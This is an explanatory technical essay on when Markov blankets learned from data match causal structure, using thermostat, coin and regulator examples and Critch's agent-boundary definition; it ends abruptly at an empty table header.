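# Why data may fail to reveal a system's Markov blanket, and what this means for finding agents automatically

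## Markov blankets and what data must satisfy to reveal them

A Markov blanket of a variable is a set of other variables that, once their values are known, makes it statistically independent of everything else. Measuring anything outside the blanket then cannot improve a prediction of the variable. Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988, and machine learning researchers have since used blankets mainly to pick out the few measurements, among thousands, that a classifier needs. Some AI safety researchers treat an agent as the part of the world that lies behind a Markov blanket, so that the blanket marks the boundary between the agent and its environment. On that view, a program might find agents by searching recorded data for blankets. Whether this would work depends on when a blanket found in data matches the causal structure that produced the data.

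Suppose a log records seven quantities every few minutes in a house with a thermostat: the weather, the room temperature, the thermostat's sensor reading, the position of its switch, whether the heater is running, whether someone is pressing an override button that also starts the heater, and the room temperature a little later. The sensor reading, the heater and the button together separate the switch from the other three. The sensor reading is needed because the weather and the room affect the switch only through the sensor, and the heater is needed because the switch affects the room only through the heater. The button is needed too, even though the button and the switch don't affect each other.

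### Reading independence off a causal graph

Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a set of variables Z when learning Y does not change the probabilities of X for someone who already knows Z:

P(X = x | Y = y, Z = z) = P(X = x | Z = z)

for all values that can occur together. A causal graph is a diagram with one node per variable and an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In the house one chain of arrows runs

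weather → room → sensor → switch → heater → later room

and further arrows run from the button to the heater, and from the weather and the earlier room temperature to the later one. The graphs in this field normally contain no loops, which is why the log needs the room temperature at two times. The heater warms the room and the room governs the heater, but only with a delay.

The causal Markov condition connects the graph to the probabilities. Under this condition, each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. In a chain such as room → sensor → switch, holding the sensor reading fixed makes the room and the switch independent. Holding a common cause fixed likewise makes its effects independent of each other.

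Holding a collider fixed has the opposite effect. A collider is a variable with two causes, and holding it fixed can make independent causes dependent. Suppose a factory tests the thermostat in a chamber and feeds random noise to its sensor, so that the switch is on half the time. A worker presses the override button half the time, also at random, so the switch and button are independent. The heater runs in 90% of the cases where the switch, the button or both are on, and in 10% of the cases where neither is. When the heater is running, the switch is on 64% of the time overall. This rises to 90% when nobody is pressing the button, since the switch is then the most likely reason the heater is running. It falls to 50% when the worker is pressing the button, since the button already explains why the heater is running.

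The rule that combines these cases is d-separation, which Peña, Nilsson and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Scalable and Data Efficient Learning of Markov Boundaries*, state as follows. A set Z d-separates two variables when it blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows on the path point. Z blocks a path in either of two situations:

- the path runs through a member of Z that is not a collider on that path;
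- the path runs through a collider, and Z contains neither the collider nor anything the collider affects, directly or indirectly.

The last clause matters because a later effect carries partial information about the collider. Conditioning on the later room temperature gives some information about the heater's state, so it also makes the switch and button slightly dependent. Whenever the causal Markov condition holds, d-separation in the graph guarantees conditional independence in the probability distribution.

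### Blanket, boundary and causal neighbourhood

A set of other variables is a Markov blanket of a target variable if, given that set, the target is independent of all the remaining variables. This requirement is weak enough that the six other variables in the thermostat log together form a blanket of the switch, because no variables remain for the switch to depend on. A Markov boundary is a blanket that contains no smaller blanket. Many authors say "blanket" for both. Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026) acknowledge this in *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* and say that, strictly, they want to learn the boundary.

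Both definitions involve only probabilities. In the true causal graph, a target's causal neighbourhood consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. For the switch, these are the sensor, the heater and the button.

d-separation shows why the causal neighbourhood is always a blanket. If a path from the target first runs backwards into a direct cause, that cause is not a collider on the path, because one of its arrows points towards the target. Holding the cause fixed therefore blocks the path. If the path runs forwards into a direct effect and on to a further effect, holding the direct effect fixed blocks it. If the path instead runs into a direct effect and then back, against an arrow, to another cause of that effect, the direct effect is a collider. Holding it fixed opens the path, so the other cause must be held fixed too, which is why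 the blanket includes the button.

The other direct causes of a variable's effects are easy to confuse with the other direct effects of its causes. *Algorithms for Large Scale Markov Blanket Discovery* (Tsamardinos and Aliferis, 2003) confuses them in its introduction, but its formal section correctly describes the variables that belong in the blanket as the other parents of the target's children. If the thermostat had a display showing the sensor reading, the display would be a direct effect of a direct cause of the switch. It would not belong in the switch's Markov blanket, because anyone who has the sensor reading learns nothing more about the switch from the display.

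Whether the neighbourhood is also a Markov boundary, meaning a blanket from which no member can be removed, depends on the probabilities as well as the graph. The faithfulness assumption is that every independence in the data comes from the causal graph, and none from coincidence, balance or design. Under faithfulness, a direct cause or effect stays dependent on the target whatever else an analyst holds fixed, and another cause of a shared effect stays dependent on the target whenever that effect is held fixed. No member can be removed, so the neighbourhood is a boundary, and Peña and colleagues cite the theorem that it is the target's only one. Without faithfulness, the neighbourhood is still a blanket, but some of its members may be unnecessary. Lee and colleagues therefore warn that the boundary in the probabilities can be smaller than the one in the graph.

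### Two ways to learn a boundary

Learning procedures usually measure how much one variable still reveals about another, when a third is already known, by conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z). This is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. It is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. In the test chamber, when nobody is pressing the button, the heater is as likely to be on as off, which is one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the switch's position lets you guess the heater's state correctly nine times in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, or 0.53 bits less. When the worker is pressing the button, the switch has no effect on the heater, and its position gives no information about the heater's state. Each situation holds half the time, so I(heater; switch | button) is about 0.27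 bits.

A program working from a log has only samples, so it estimates the conditional mutual information and runs a conditional independence test to decide whether the true value is zero. For categorical data, G², a standard test statistic, is proportional to the estimated conditional mutual information (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026, *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*).

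Both procedures are easiest to follow on the chamber's four variables: switch, button, heater and later temperature. Suppose the chamber ends up warm in 80% of the cases where the heater ran and in 20% of the cases where it did not. The true causal neighbourhood of the switch is then the heater and the button. (The house would not do for a four-variable example. With the weather and the earlier room temperature left out of the log, they would act as hidden common causes of the switch and the later temperature.) The percentages above imply these values, in bits, for what each variable reveals about the switch:

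| Variable | Nothing held fixed | Heater held fixed | Both other variables held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | 0.147 | – | 0.179 |
| Button | 0 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Later temperature | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |

Total conditioning tests each variable against the target with all the others held fixed, and keeps those that are still dependent. It uses only the last column, so it keeps the heater and the button and drops the later temperature. Pellet and Elisseeff (2008), in *Using Markov Blankets for Causal Structure Learning*, prove that under faithfulness the variables that pass this test are exactly the causal neighbourhood. They also connect total conditioning to an older idea in machine learning, the "strongly relevant" feature, which has information about the target that no other variable supplies.

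Greedy search instead builds the set one variable at a time. IAMB, a version proposed by Tsamardinos and Aliferis, starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the variable with the strongest dependence on the target given the set so far. When no remaining variable is dependent on the target given the set, it drops any member that is independent of the target given the other members. In the chamber, IAMB adds the heater first, at 0.147 bits. With the heater in the set, the later temperature's dependence on the target falls to zero and the button's rises from zero to 0.119 bits, so IAMB adds the button second. It then adds no other variables and drops neither of these.

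Pruning matters when variables enter in a worse order. Grow-Shrink, an older greedy method, admits any variable that is dependent on the target given the current set, a rule that *Information Theoretic Methods for Variable Selection* states as a conditional mutual information above zero. Suppose a program examines the later temperature first and admits it at 0.045 bits. The button enters next, at 0.042 bits, because the later temperature is an effect of the collider, and the heater enters last. Given the heater and the button, the later temperature gives no further information about the switch, so the pruning pass removes it. Implementations often rank the variables once, at the start, by their dependence on the target alone. Tsamardinos and Aliferis object that this ranks variables like the button last, because they can be independent of the target until the set includes an effect they share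 with it, and that more false members will have entered by then.

The same argument shows that greedy search finds the right set in either version. Under faithfulness, the target's direct causes and effects remain dependent on it whatever the current set is, so they all enter. Once the effects are in the set, their other causes become dependent on the target and enter too. Any variable outside the neighbourhood is independent of the target given any set that contains the neighbourhood, so the pruning pass removes the extra variables one at a time. Peña and colleagues showed that IAMB needs somewhat less than faithfulness. It returns a Markov boundary if the probabilities have the composition property, which means that whenever the target is independent of each of two variables separately, it is independent of the pair.

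The two procedures have very different data requirements. Total conditioning needs only one test per variable, but each test holds all the other variables fixed, and in a log with hundreds of variables hardly any two records match on the rest. This problem is milder for Gaussian data, for which Pellet and Elisseeff built a fast algorithm. Greedy search runs more tests, but each holds fewer variables fixed. In 2003, most of the IAMB variants took under twenty minutes on simulated networks of 1,000 variables.

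Both procedures return an unlabelled set, here {heater, button}, rather than a causal diagram, so the output doesn't show which members are causes and which are effects. Often the data cannot settle this either, because the chains X → Z → Y and X ← Z ← Y and the fork X ← Z → Y all imply the same single independence, X from Y given Z. Colliders are the exception. Switch and button are independent, but become dependent when the heater is held fixed. Under faithfulness no chain or fork produces that pattern, so a program that runs the extra tests can conclude that both arrows point into the heater.

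### Critch's definition of an agent boundary

Directions matter for agents, because an agent's boundary has a side for perceiving and a side for acting. The definition that AI safety researchers most often start from is by Andrew Critch, who set it out in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a process whose future depends on its past only through its present state, and splits that state into four parts:

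- the viscera, V, which is the inside of the system;
- the active boundary, A, which the inside mainly controls and which one can read as the system's actions;
- the passive boundary, P, which the environment mainly controls and which one can read as its perceptions;
- the environment, E, which is everything else.

For the thermostat a natural split puts the control circuit and its switch inside, makes the sensor reading the passive boundary and the heater the active one, and leaves the room and the weather in the environment. Influence should then run from environment to sensor to circuit to heater and back to the environment. Critch measures departures from this pattern with two quantities. Infiltration is the information that the present environment gives about the system's next state, for someone who already knows the system's present state and boundary:

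I(next V, next A ; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration is the mirror image, the information that the present inside gives about the next state of the passive boundary and the environment, for someone who already knows the present boundary and environment:

I(next P, next E ; V | A, P, E)

Each is aggregated over time, for instance by taking the average or the maximum. If both are zero, everything that passes between the inside and the environment goes through the boundary in the proper direction. If waste heat from the thermostat's circuit warmed its sensor, that would count as exfiltration, because the heat would go from the inside to the passive boundary without going through the heater.

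The override button shows that infiltration depends on how the variables are split. If the button is assigned to the environment, it acts in the test chamber on the heater, which is part of the active boundary, without passing through the sensor. The switch and the button have symmetrical roles there, so the calculation is the same as before. Given the switch, the button provides 0.27 bits about the heater's next state, and that is the infiltration at each step. If the button is instead assigned to the passive boundary, as a second input beside the sensor, infiltration falls to zero, even though the chamber itself is unchanged.

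Critch also requires that a living system's inside and boundary together carry out a decision-making process that keeps the whole arrangement in existence. A decision rule, in this sense, predicts the system's next inside and next actions from V, A and P alone, so it can be exactly right only if infiltration is zero. Critch expects no real system to meet that standard and calls the boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". The definition therefore allows small leaks. A commenter on Abram Demski's post *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, which disputes that agents have boundaries of this kind, argues that these leaks mean Critch's boundary is not a Markov blanket in the strict sense.

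*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of Critch's proposal, defines a violation of a person's boundary as infiltration across that person's Markov blanket. It then raises the question of how an AI system would locate the blankets it is supposed to respect, and suggests "causal discovery", the family of methods that includes total conditioning and greedy search. The support for this is thin. The post reports only that a researcher in the field, when asked whether such methods could find agents in the real world, seemed to think it possible. Another problem is that Critch's V, A, P and E together make up the complete state of the world, while a log contains only what somebody chose to measure.

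### The inference from data to boundary

Inferring a causal boundary from a log requires an argument that rests on several assumptions. Averin and colleagues list four for methods of this kind: the causal Markov condition, faithfulness, no unmeasured common causes, and correct decisions by the statistical tests. The version of the argument below assumes the Markov condition, as most of the literature does, and gives redundancy and selection separate lines because they cause different problems.

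1. The data are faithful to the causal graph. This fails when, for example, two causal routes cancel each other out.
2. There is no redundancy or determinism: no variable or set of variables can stand in for another as a source of information about the target, and none is a fixed function of others. Where this fails, several different sets can be equally good boundaries.
3. There are no hidden common causes: the log includes every variable that affects two or more of the recorded ones. Otherwise the boundary also takes in variables that connect to the target only through chains of colliders, as Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Local Learning for Covariate Selection in Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation*, describe.
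4. There is no selection: whether a case enters the log does not depend on the values of its variables. A log kept only while the heater is running holds a collider fixed without anyone having decided to.
5. There are enough data, in the form of independent cases, for every conditional independence test to give the right answer.

Conclusion: the boundary that a learning procedure returns is the target's causal neighbourhood.

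The premises overlap. Strict faithfulness entails the intersection property, which guarantees a single Markov boundary, so redundancy that produces several boundaries also violates premise 1. The intersection property does not entail faithfulness, however. *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues, 2013) treats faithful distributions as a special case of those with the intersection property, so a target can have a unique boundary that is missing some of its real causes. Some methods do without premises 3 and 4. Fast Causal Inference, for instance, allows for both hidden common causes and selection, but it needs many more tests, leaves some arrows in its diagram undecided, and still requires faithfulness and correct tests.

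## When real causal links leave no dependence in the data

Researchers trust faithfulness less than the other assumptions that connect a causal graph to data. Zhalama, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ASP-based Discovery of Semi-Markovian Causal Models under Weaker Assumptions*, call the causal Markov condition almost universally accepted and faithfulness much more questionable. Faithfulness is the converse of the Markov condition. For any variables X and Y and any set S of the remaining variables,

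X ⊥ Y | S only if S d-separates X and Y in the causal graph,

where "X ⊥ Y | S" means that X and Y are independent given S.

The thermostat log has seven variables, which make 21 pairs. Each pair has 32 possible sets of other variables to hold fixed, so faithfulness covers 672 statements about whether two variables are independent. If the distribution has the intersection property, a target's Markov boundary consists of the variables that stay dependent on it given all the others, so the switch's boundary depends on only six of these statements. An accidental independence among the other statements can mislead a program that draws the whole graph but leave the switch's boundary unchanged.

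### Cancellation

Suppose a log records three normally distributed quantities. X has variance 1, Y is X plus noise, and Z is X plus Y plus more noise, where both noise terms are independent and have variance 1. X directly affects Y and Z, so its causal neighbourhood is {Y, Z}. Z equals 2X plus the two noise terms, which gives it a variance of 6, a covariance of 2 with X and a covariance of 3 with Y. The covariance of X and Y is 1. For normal variables, the covariance of X and Y given Z is then

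Cov(X, Y) − Cov(X, Z) · Cov(Y, Z) / Var(Z) = 1 − 2·3/6 = 0,

and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent.

With these coefficients, two dependences between X and Y cancel exactly. The direct link makes high values of X go with high values of Y. Holding the collider Z fixed has the opposite effect, because for a given total, a higher X leaves less for Y to contribute.

Both learning procedures return {Z} as X's Markov boundary. Greedy search adds Z first, because Z gives 0.79 bits of information about X and Y gives 0.5, and then leaves Y out because it adds nothing once Z is known. Total conditioning drops Y for the same reason. The result is correct as far as the probabilities go, since anyone who knows Z can predict X equally well with or without Y.

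More data would not help, because a different causal system produces exactly the same distribution. Let Z have variance 6, let X be a third of Z plus noise of variance 1/3, and let Y be half of Z plus noise of variance 1/2. In that system Z causes both X and Y, which have no direct link, yet every variance and covariance is the same. A program given only the log cannot tell which of the two systems produced it. A log of X and Y alone would have given a better answer about Y, because X's boundary would then be {Y}.

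If a is the effect of X on Y, b that of X on Z, and c that of Y on Z, and each noise term has variance 1, then X and Y are independent given Z exactly when a = bc. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) uses the same equation in a four-variable example, but its algorithm never runs the one misleading test. It works out from other tests that the shared effect is downstream and stops conditioning on it. With three variables, the algorithm has no other tests to work from.

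The best-known cancellation in the literature does less damage to boundaries. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) recounts Hesslow's 1976 example, in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is a cause of thrombosis. If the two effects balance, pills and thrombosis are independent. But they become dependent once pregnancy is held fixed, so both procedures still return {pills, pregnancy} as the boundary of thrombosis. However, a program that infers the direction of the causal links will wrongly conclude that pills and thrombosis are separate causes of pregnancy.

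### Interaction and the composition property

Let T be the exclusive-or of two fair coins, so that T is 1 when exactly one lands heads, with a random error that flips the result 10% of the time. Either coin alone provides 0 bits of information about T, which is still 1 half the time however that coin lands. Once one coin is known, the other provides 0.53 bits, and someone who sees both can predict T correctly 90% of the time.

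Greedy search finds no variable that on its own depends on T, so it stops with an empty boundary. Total conditioning correctly keeps both coins.

The guarantee for greedy search assumes the composition property, which rules out this situation. The coins violate it because T is independent of each coin separately but not of the pair. Jointly normal variables always satisfy it, so greedy search did not have this problem in the cancellation example.

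The two failures therefore need different remedies. In the cancellation example, the Markov boundary in the probabilities is smaller than the causal neighbourhood, so no algorithm could recover the full neighbourhood from the data. In the coin example, the Markov boundary is exactly the causal neighbourhood but greedy search misses it, so a better search algorithm could help.

In the coin data, T and the two coins are independent in pairs, but any two become dependent once the third is held fixed. Marx and Mooij's group point out that this pattern does not show which of the three is the effect. A program can therefore put both coins in T's boundary without knowing whether they are its causes.

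Greedy search fails completely only if both coins are fair. If one of them lands heads 60% of the time, the fair coin carries about 0.02 bits of information on T. A greedy search with plenty of records therefore admits the fair coin, and then the biased coin, which adds 0.51 bits. Continuous variables can behave like the coins. Marx and colleagues describe a case in which X and Z are normal and Y takes its sign from the product XZ and its size from independent noise. Tests on pairs of variables usually miss the dependence, but a test on all three together reliably detects it.

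### Regulation

Suppose a heater offsets the weather. All quantities are deviations from their averages. The outdoor temperature O has variance 1, the heater's output H is −O plus an error of variance 0.01, and the room temperature is O + H plus noise of variance 1. The outdoor temperature and the heater both affect the room directly, so both belong to its causal neighbourhood.

The heater's output almost exactly cancels the weather's effect on the room temperature. The room temperature has zero correlation with the weather and a correlation of about 0.01 with the heater. Holding the weather fixed raises the correlation between room and heater to about 0.1. Reliably distinguishing a correlation of 0.01 from zero takes on the order of 80,000 independent records, while 0.1 takes about 800. On a log of ordinary length, greedy search would therefore probably return an empty boundary, whereas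 total conditioning would find both variables. Together, the weather and the heater account for only 1% of the variance in the room temperature. If the heater jammed, the weather alone would account for half of the variance.

Better regulation makes the dependence harder to detect. If s is the variance of the heater's error, the correlation between room and heater is s/(1 + s), and with the weather held fixed it is √(s/(1 + s)). Cutting s from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the second correlation from 0.1 to 0.01. So a search for dependence will find a poor regulator more easily than a good one.

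The heater in this example senses the weather directly, which few real controllers do. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a feedback controller that senses only the quantity it regulates. Its output rises or falls at a rate proportional to the gap between a reference value and its perception, and the perception is the sum of the output and an outside disturbance. Kennaway held the reference constant, let the disturbance vary over about a second, and ran the controller, which settles in about a hundredth of a second, for 1,000 simulated seconds. The correlations were:

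| | Perception | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.002 | −0.999 |
| Perception | – | 0.043 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in these runs. The perception is the only varying quantity that directly affects the output, yet the two are uncorrelated. The disturbance affects the output only through the perception but correlates almost perfectly with the output. A program that picked the output's neighbours by correlation would choose the disturbance and leave out the perception.

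The correlation between output and perception approaches zero over a long run, whatever the controller's gain. When the reference is zero, the perception is proportional to the output's rate of change. The output times its rate of change, summed over time, equals half the change in the squared output between the start and end of the run. This sum stays bounded however long the run is, so the average of the product goes to zero.

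Conditioning on the disturbance recovers some of the missing dependence. If the log contains the whole disturbance, output, perception and disturbance satisfy an exact equation, which causes other problems. If the log contains only a part that accounts for 90% of the disturbance's variance, the correlation between the perception and the sum of output and recorded disturbance falls from 1 to 0.13, because the unrecorded part varies about seven times as much as the tightly controlled perception. Fast recording would be more useful. Over intervals well below a hundredth of a second, each change in the output closely follows the current perception, and a program that used the time stamps could detect the link. Kennaway notes that a published method for such systems calls for sampling more slowly than any transient effects, which discards this information.

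Many agents are regulators in this sense. An animal keeps its body temperature steady, a driver keeps a distance from the car in front, and a treasurer keeps a cash balance near a target. Each succeeds by removing a dependence that a boundary search relies on, so we should expect good regulators to break faithfulness, or to come so close that we could not detect the difference in an ordinary log. Not everything an agent does is regulation. When an investor tries to make a fund grow as fast as possible, for example, the outcomes depend heavily on the investor's choices. Regulation also creates dependence elsewhere. In the heater example, the correlation between weather and heater is −0.995.

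### Are exact violations too improbable to matter?

The standard defence of faithfulness is that exact violations require a coincidence. In the X, Y, Z example, the coefficients have to satisfy a = bc. In the three-dimensional space of possible coefficients, the points that satisfy this equation form a surface, which has no volume. If the coefficients were drawn from any smooth probability distribution, the chance of landing exactly on that surface would be zero. Every other accidental independence in a linear system requires its own equation, and a finite number of such surfaces still has no volume. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved this for linear models, and Meek (1995), in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks*, proved the counterpart for discrete variables. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) goes beyond these two families and shows that, among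 all the distributions that fit a given graph, the faithful ones form a dense, open set. This means that some faithful distribution lies arbitrarily close to every unfaithful one, and a small enough change to a faithful one leaves it faithful.

In *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* (2013), the philosopher Holly Andersen objects that the parameters of natural systems are not drawn at random. She compares unfaithful systems to rational numbers. A real number drawn at random from a line is almost certainly irrational, yet people meet rational numbers all the time because they do not pick numbers at random. Her main example is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity changes with the tides. Two ion pumps in their muscle cells together hold the internal ion balance steady. External salinity affects that balance by several routes, yet the balance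 is independent of salinity across the range in which the slugs live. Slugs with badly matched pumps would have died of ion imbalance, so the survivors disproportionately have balanced parameters.

Zhalama and colleagues also observe that a system may be designed so that several causal pathways balance. The philosopher Weinberger recounts an argument by Cartwright and Hoover that cancellation is probable wherever a policymaker is trying to bring it about. A central bank that offset every shock to inflation would be an example.

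Andersen's argument from selection shows that selection makes near-balance common, but not exact balance. The proof that exact balance has probability zero needs only a smooth distribution over parameter values, even one with a sharp peak at the balance point, though she says it treats all values as equally probable. In practice, as Andersen argues, near-balance may have the same effect as exact balance. If measurement error is larger than the remaining imbalance, or if a system restores its equilibrium in 50 milliseconds and an instrument samples it every 500 milliseconds, the recorded data will look unfaithful whether or not the system is. Near-violations also occur without selection. Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, generated random six-variable systems, and about half had at least one real dependence weaker than a correlation of 0.03.

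A causal link can leave exactly zero dependence in the data when a mechanism enforces the independence. With an integrating controller, the dependence is zero for every value of the gain. Encryption can also remove it. A one-time pad combines each message bit with a random key bit using exclusive-or. Each key bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the encrypted bit is independent of the message bit. The cipher's designer chose equal probabilities for this reason.

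### What weaker assumptions rescue

Much of the work since has looked for assumptions weaker than faithfulness that still let a program learn something. One of these, adjacency-faithfulness, requires only that two variables joined by an arrow are dependent whatever else is held fixed. Zhalama and colleagues call a weaker assumption "conservative" if it rules out the same graphs as faithfulness whenever faithfulness holds. Adjacency-faithfulness is conservative for systems with no hidden common causes, so replacing faithfulness with it there loses nothing in theory. But it doesn't help with the coins or with X, Y and Z, because in both examples a direct cause is independent of its effect given some set of variables.

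Marx, Gretton and Mooij weaken the assumption further, to 2-adjacency faithfulness. If two directly linked variables fail to stay dependent, they must form a trio with another member of the blanket. Any two members of the trio must be dependent whenever the third is held fixed, whatever else is also held fixed. The two coins and T form such a trio. They also extend the growing phase of the Grow-Shrink algorithm to admit any variable that becomes dependent on the target when one further variable is held fixed. The new version tests each coin while holding the other fixed, gets 0.53 bits, and admits both. The pruning phase needs no change. Marx, Gretton and Mooij prove that the new version recovers the causal neighbourhood under the Markov condition, 2-adjacency faithfulness, and one more assumption about the other causes of shared effects.

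The modified search needs more tests than the original. In a log of 1,000 variables, a single pass over all candidates and partners takes nearly a million. It also looks only one variable ahead. If T depends on whether the number of heads among three fair coins is odd or even, no two of the coins together reveal anything about T, so the modified search, like the original, stops without finding any of them.

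Sparsest-graph methods assume that the true graph is the simplest one that satisfies the Markov condition. Raskutti and Uhler (2013), in *Learning directed acyclic graphs based on sparsest permutations*, build a graph for every possible order of the variables, drawing an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one whenever the two are dependent given all the other variables that precede the later one. They then keep the graph with the fewest arrows. With two coins, every order gives two arrows, so three graphs tie, and in all three T's neighbourhood consists of both coins. The number of orders is an obstacle, since ten variables already have 3.6 million, but later versions search the orders greedily.

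With X, Y and Z, the method prefers the wrong graph. The order X, Y, Z gives the true graph, with three arrows. The order X, Z, Y gives only two, because X and Y are independent given Z. The table compares the procedures on the examples so far, if each had unlimited data:

| Target and its true causal neighbourhood | Greedy search | Total conditioning | Modified Grow-Shrink | Sparsest graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
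| X: Y, Z | Z | Z | Z | Z |
| T: two coins | nothing | both | both | both |
| T: three coins | nothing | all three | nothing | all three |
| Room: weather, heater | both | both | both | both |

The last row needs a caveat. In the heater example, the weather and the room temperature are exactly independent, but they become dependent when the heater's output is held fixed. The sparsest graph for that pattern has two arrows, from the weather and the room temperature into the heater. The room's boundary is correct, but the heater appears as an effect of the temperature it helps produce, so for an agent, an action would be mistaken for a perception.

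Raskutti and Uhler prove that every failure of their method is detectable under two conditions, one of which is triangle-faithfulness. This requires faithfulness within every group of three variables that all have direct links to one another. X, Y and Z form such a triangle, as do pills, pregnancy and thrombosis, and the weather, the heater and the room. Any regulator that responds directly to a disturbance forms one with the disturbance and the regulated quantity, because the disturbance affects both of the others and the regulator affects the regulated quantity. The condition therefore excludes the cases that matter most for agents. Kennaway checked it for a feedback loop with a varying reference and found that six of the twelve correlations it requires to be nonzero were zero.

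### Detecting a failure from the data

*Faithful graphical representations of local independence* (2023) calls a failure of faithfulness detectable if no other graph is faithful to the independences in the data. The failure in the coin example is detectable. Any two of the three variables are independent, so a faithful graph cannot have any arrows, but a graph with no arrows implies that the two coins together reveal nothing about T, which is false. The failure in the example with X, Y and Z is undetectable, because a graph with Z as the common cause of X and Y is faithful to the independences. Kennaway finds the same for his controllers, whose data are always faithful to some causal graph but never to the real one.

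In 2025 two groups studied how far a program can check its own output with independence tests. Both started from the PC algorithm, a widely used method that begins with a link between every pair of variables, deletes a link as soon as it finds the pair independent given some set of other variables, and then directs the remaining links where it can. Because it stops testing a pair once it deletes their link, it leaves many tests unrun. The graph it produces implies results for those tests too.

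Only some of the spare tests help show whether a graph fits the data. *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models* (2025) separates results that follow from the laws of probability from results that follow only if a graph describes the data. Suppose a program has found that X is independent of Y given Z, and independent of W given Y and Z. Then X is independent of W given Z in every distribution, so testing this can catch a statistical error but can't show whether a graph fits. By contrast, if X depends on Z and Z depends on Y, X need not depend on Y. Under faithfulness, however, a chain X → Z → Y implies that X depends on Y, so testing for that dependence is a real check on the chain.

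Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *How PC-based Methods Err*, turn this kind of check into a score: how often the results of the tests that PC has already run disagree with the graph it returns. In one of their examples, X affects Z, Z affects W, and Y equals 2X − 2W plus noise, so that the two routes from X to Y cancel. PC finds X and Y independent and deletes their link, leaving the chain X – Z – W – Y. That chain implies that X and Y are dependent, which contradicts the very test that removed the link, and the score picks up the contradiction. (A boundary search would have had no difficulty here. X's neighbourhood is {Z, W, Y}, and all three are dependent on X given the other two.)

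The same authors show how a wrong graph can go undetected. They let X affect Y and Y affect Z, each with a coefficient of 0.2, so the total effect of X on Z is only 0.04. In most simulations, even with 10,000 samples, PC treats X and Z as independent, deletes their link without testing them with Y held fixed, and makes Y their common effect. That graph is consistent with every test PC ran. Testing X and Z with Y held fixed would expose the error, because they are independent given Y but would be dependent if Y were their common effect. Computing the score on subsets of the data can also help separate small-sample errors like this one from failures of the assumptions.

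Running more tests doesn't help with the X, Y, Z triangle. Every possible test agrees with the graph that PC returns, so the graph would get a perfect score even though it is wrong. In *Local Causal Discovery for Estimating Causal Effects*, Gupta, Childers and Lipton (2023) run two algorithms that rely on different parts of faithfulness. In one of their examples, holding a collider fixed cancels the dependence from a real link, as in the triangle. One algorithm deletes the link and then fails to identify a direct cause of the target, while the other identifies that cause with a separate set of tests. They can switch algorithms when a check fails, but they say their checks detect only some violations of faithfulness.

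Failures of faithfulness may be easier to detect in logs that record events in sequence. One process is locally independent of another if the other's past doesn't help predict its next moment. *Faithful graphical representations of local independence* proves that, given the Markov condition, every failure of faithfulness in graphs of local independence is detectable with unlimited data, provided that deleting any arrow from the true graph would break the Markov condition. A perfect regulator violates this last requirement. If the heater offset the weather without any error, the room temperature would vary only with its own noise, and a graph with no arrows into the room would also satisfy the Markov condition.

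## When several sets of variables are equally good boundaries

In the failures described so far, the target had a single Markov boundary. When some variables are redundant, such as two sensors that always show the same reading, a target can have two or more, and no amount of data gives a reason to prefer one over another.

### Why the intersection property gives a single boundary

A distribution has the intersection property if, for any target T and any separate sets of variables A, B and S,

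T ⊥ A | (B, S) and T ⊥ B | (A, S) together imply T ⊥ (A, B) | S.

If A adds no information beyond B and S, and B adds none beyond A and S, then A and B together add none beyond S.

Suppose T had two different boundaries, M and N. Let S be the variables they share, A the variables only in M, and B the variables only in N. A boundary contains no smaller blanket, so neither M nor N contains the other, and A and B each have at least one member. Because M is a blanket, T ⊥ B | (A, S). Because N is a blanket, T ⊥ A | (B, S). By the intersection property, A and B together give no further information about T once S is known. The variables outside M and N give no further information once S, A and B are known, so they also give none once S is known. S is therefore a blanket smaller than M, which contradicts the assumption that M is a boundary.

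*Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (Jiang, Aragam and Veitch, 2023) gives a shorter proof that covers boundaries with no members in common. *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (2021) contains the step that completes the proof, which is that the overlap of two blankets is itself a blanket.

The property holds whenever the distribution is strictly positive, meaning that any values that can occur separately can also occur together. Independent noise of unlimited range on every variable is enough to ensure this. Two sensors that always agree violate the condition, because one never reads 18 degrees while the other reads 25.

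### A copy of a cause

Let A be a fair coin, let T equal A except for a random error in 10% of cases, and let B be an exact copy of A that has no effect on T. A and B each provide 0.53 bits of information about T, and neither adds any information once the other is known. Both {A} and {B} are therefore Markov boundaries of T, although only A causes T. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos (2021), in *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions*, call two sets information equivalent when, as here, the target is independent of each set given the other.

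Greedy search finds a tie at 0.53 bits, adds whichever variable it meets first, and then stops because the other adds nothing. Total conditioning tests A with B held fixed and drops A, then tests B with A held fixed and drops B. It returns an empty set for a target that either variable predicts correctly nine times in ten. The two procedures failed the other way round when T was the exclusive-or of two coins. If T is the exclusive-or of two coins that each have a copy, both fail:

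| What T depends on | Markov boundaries | Greedy search | Total conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
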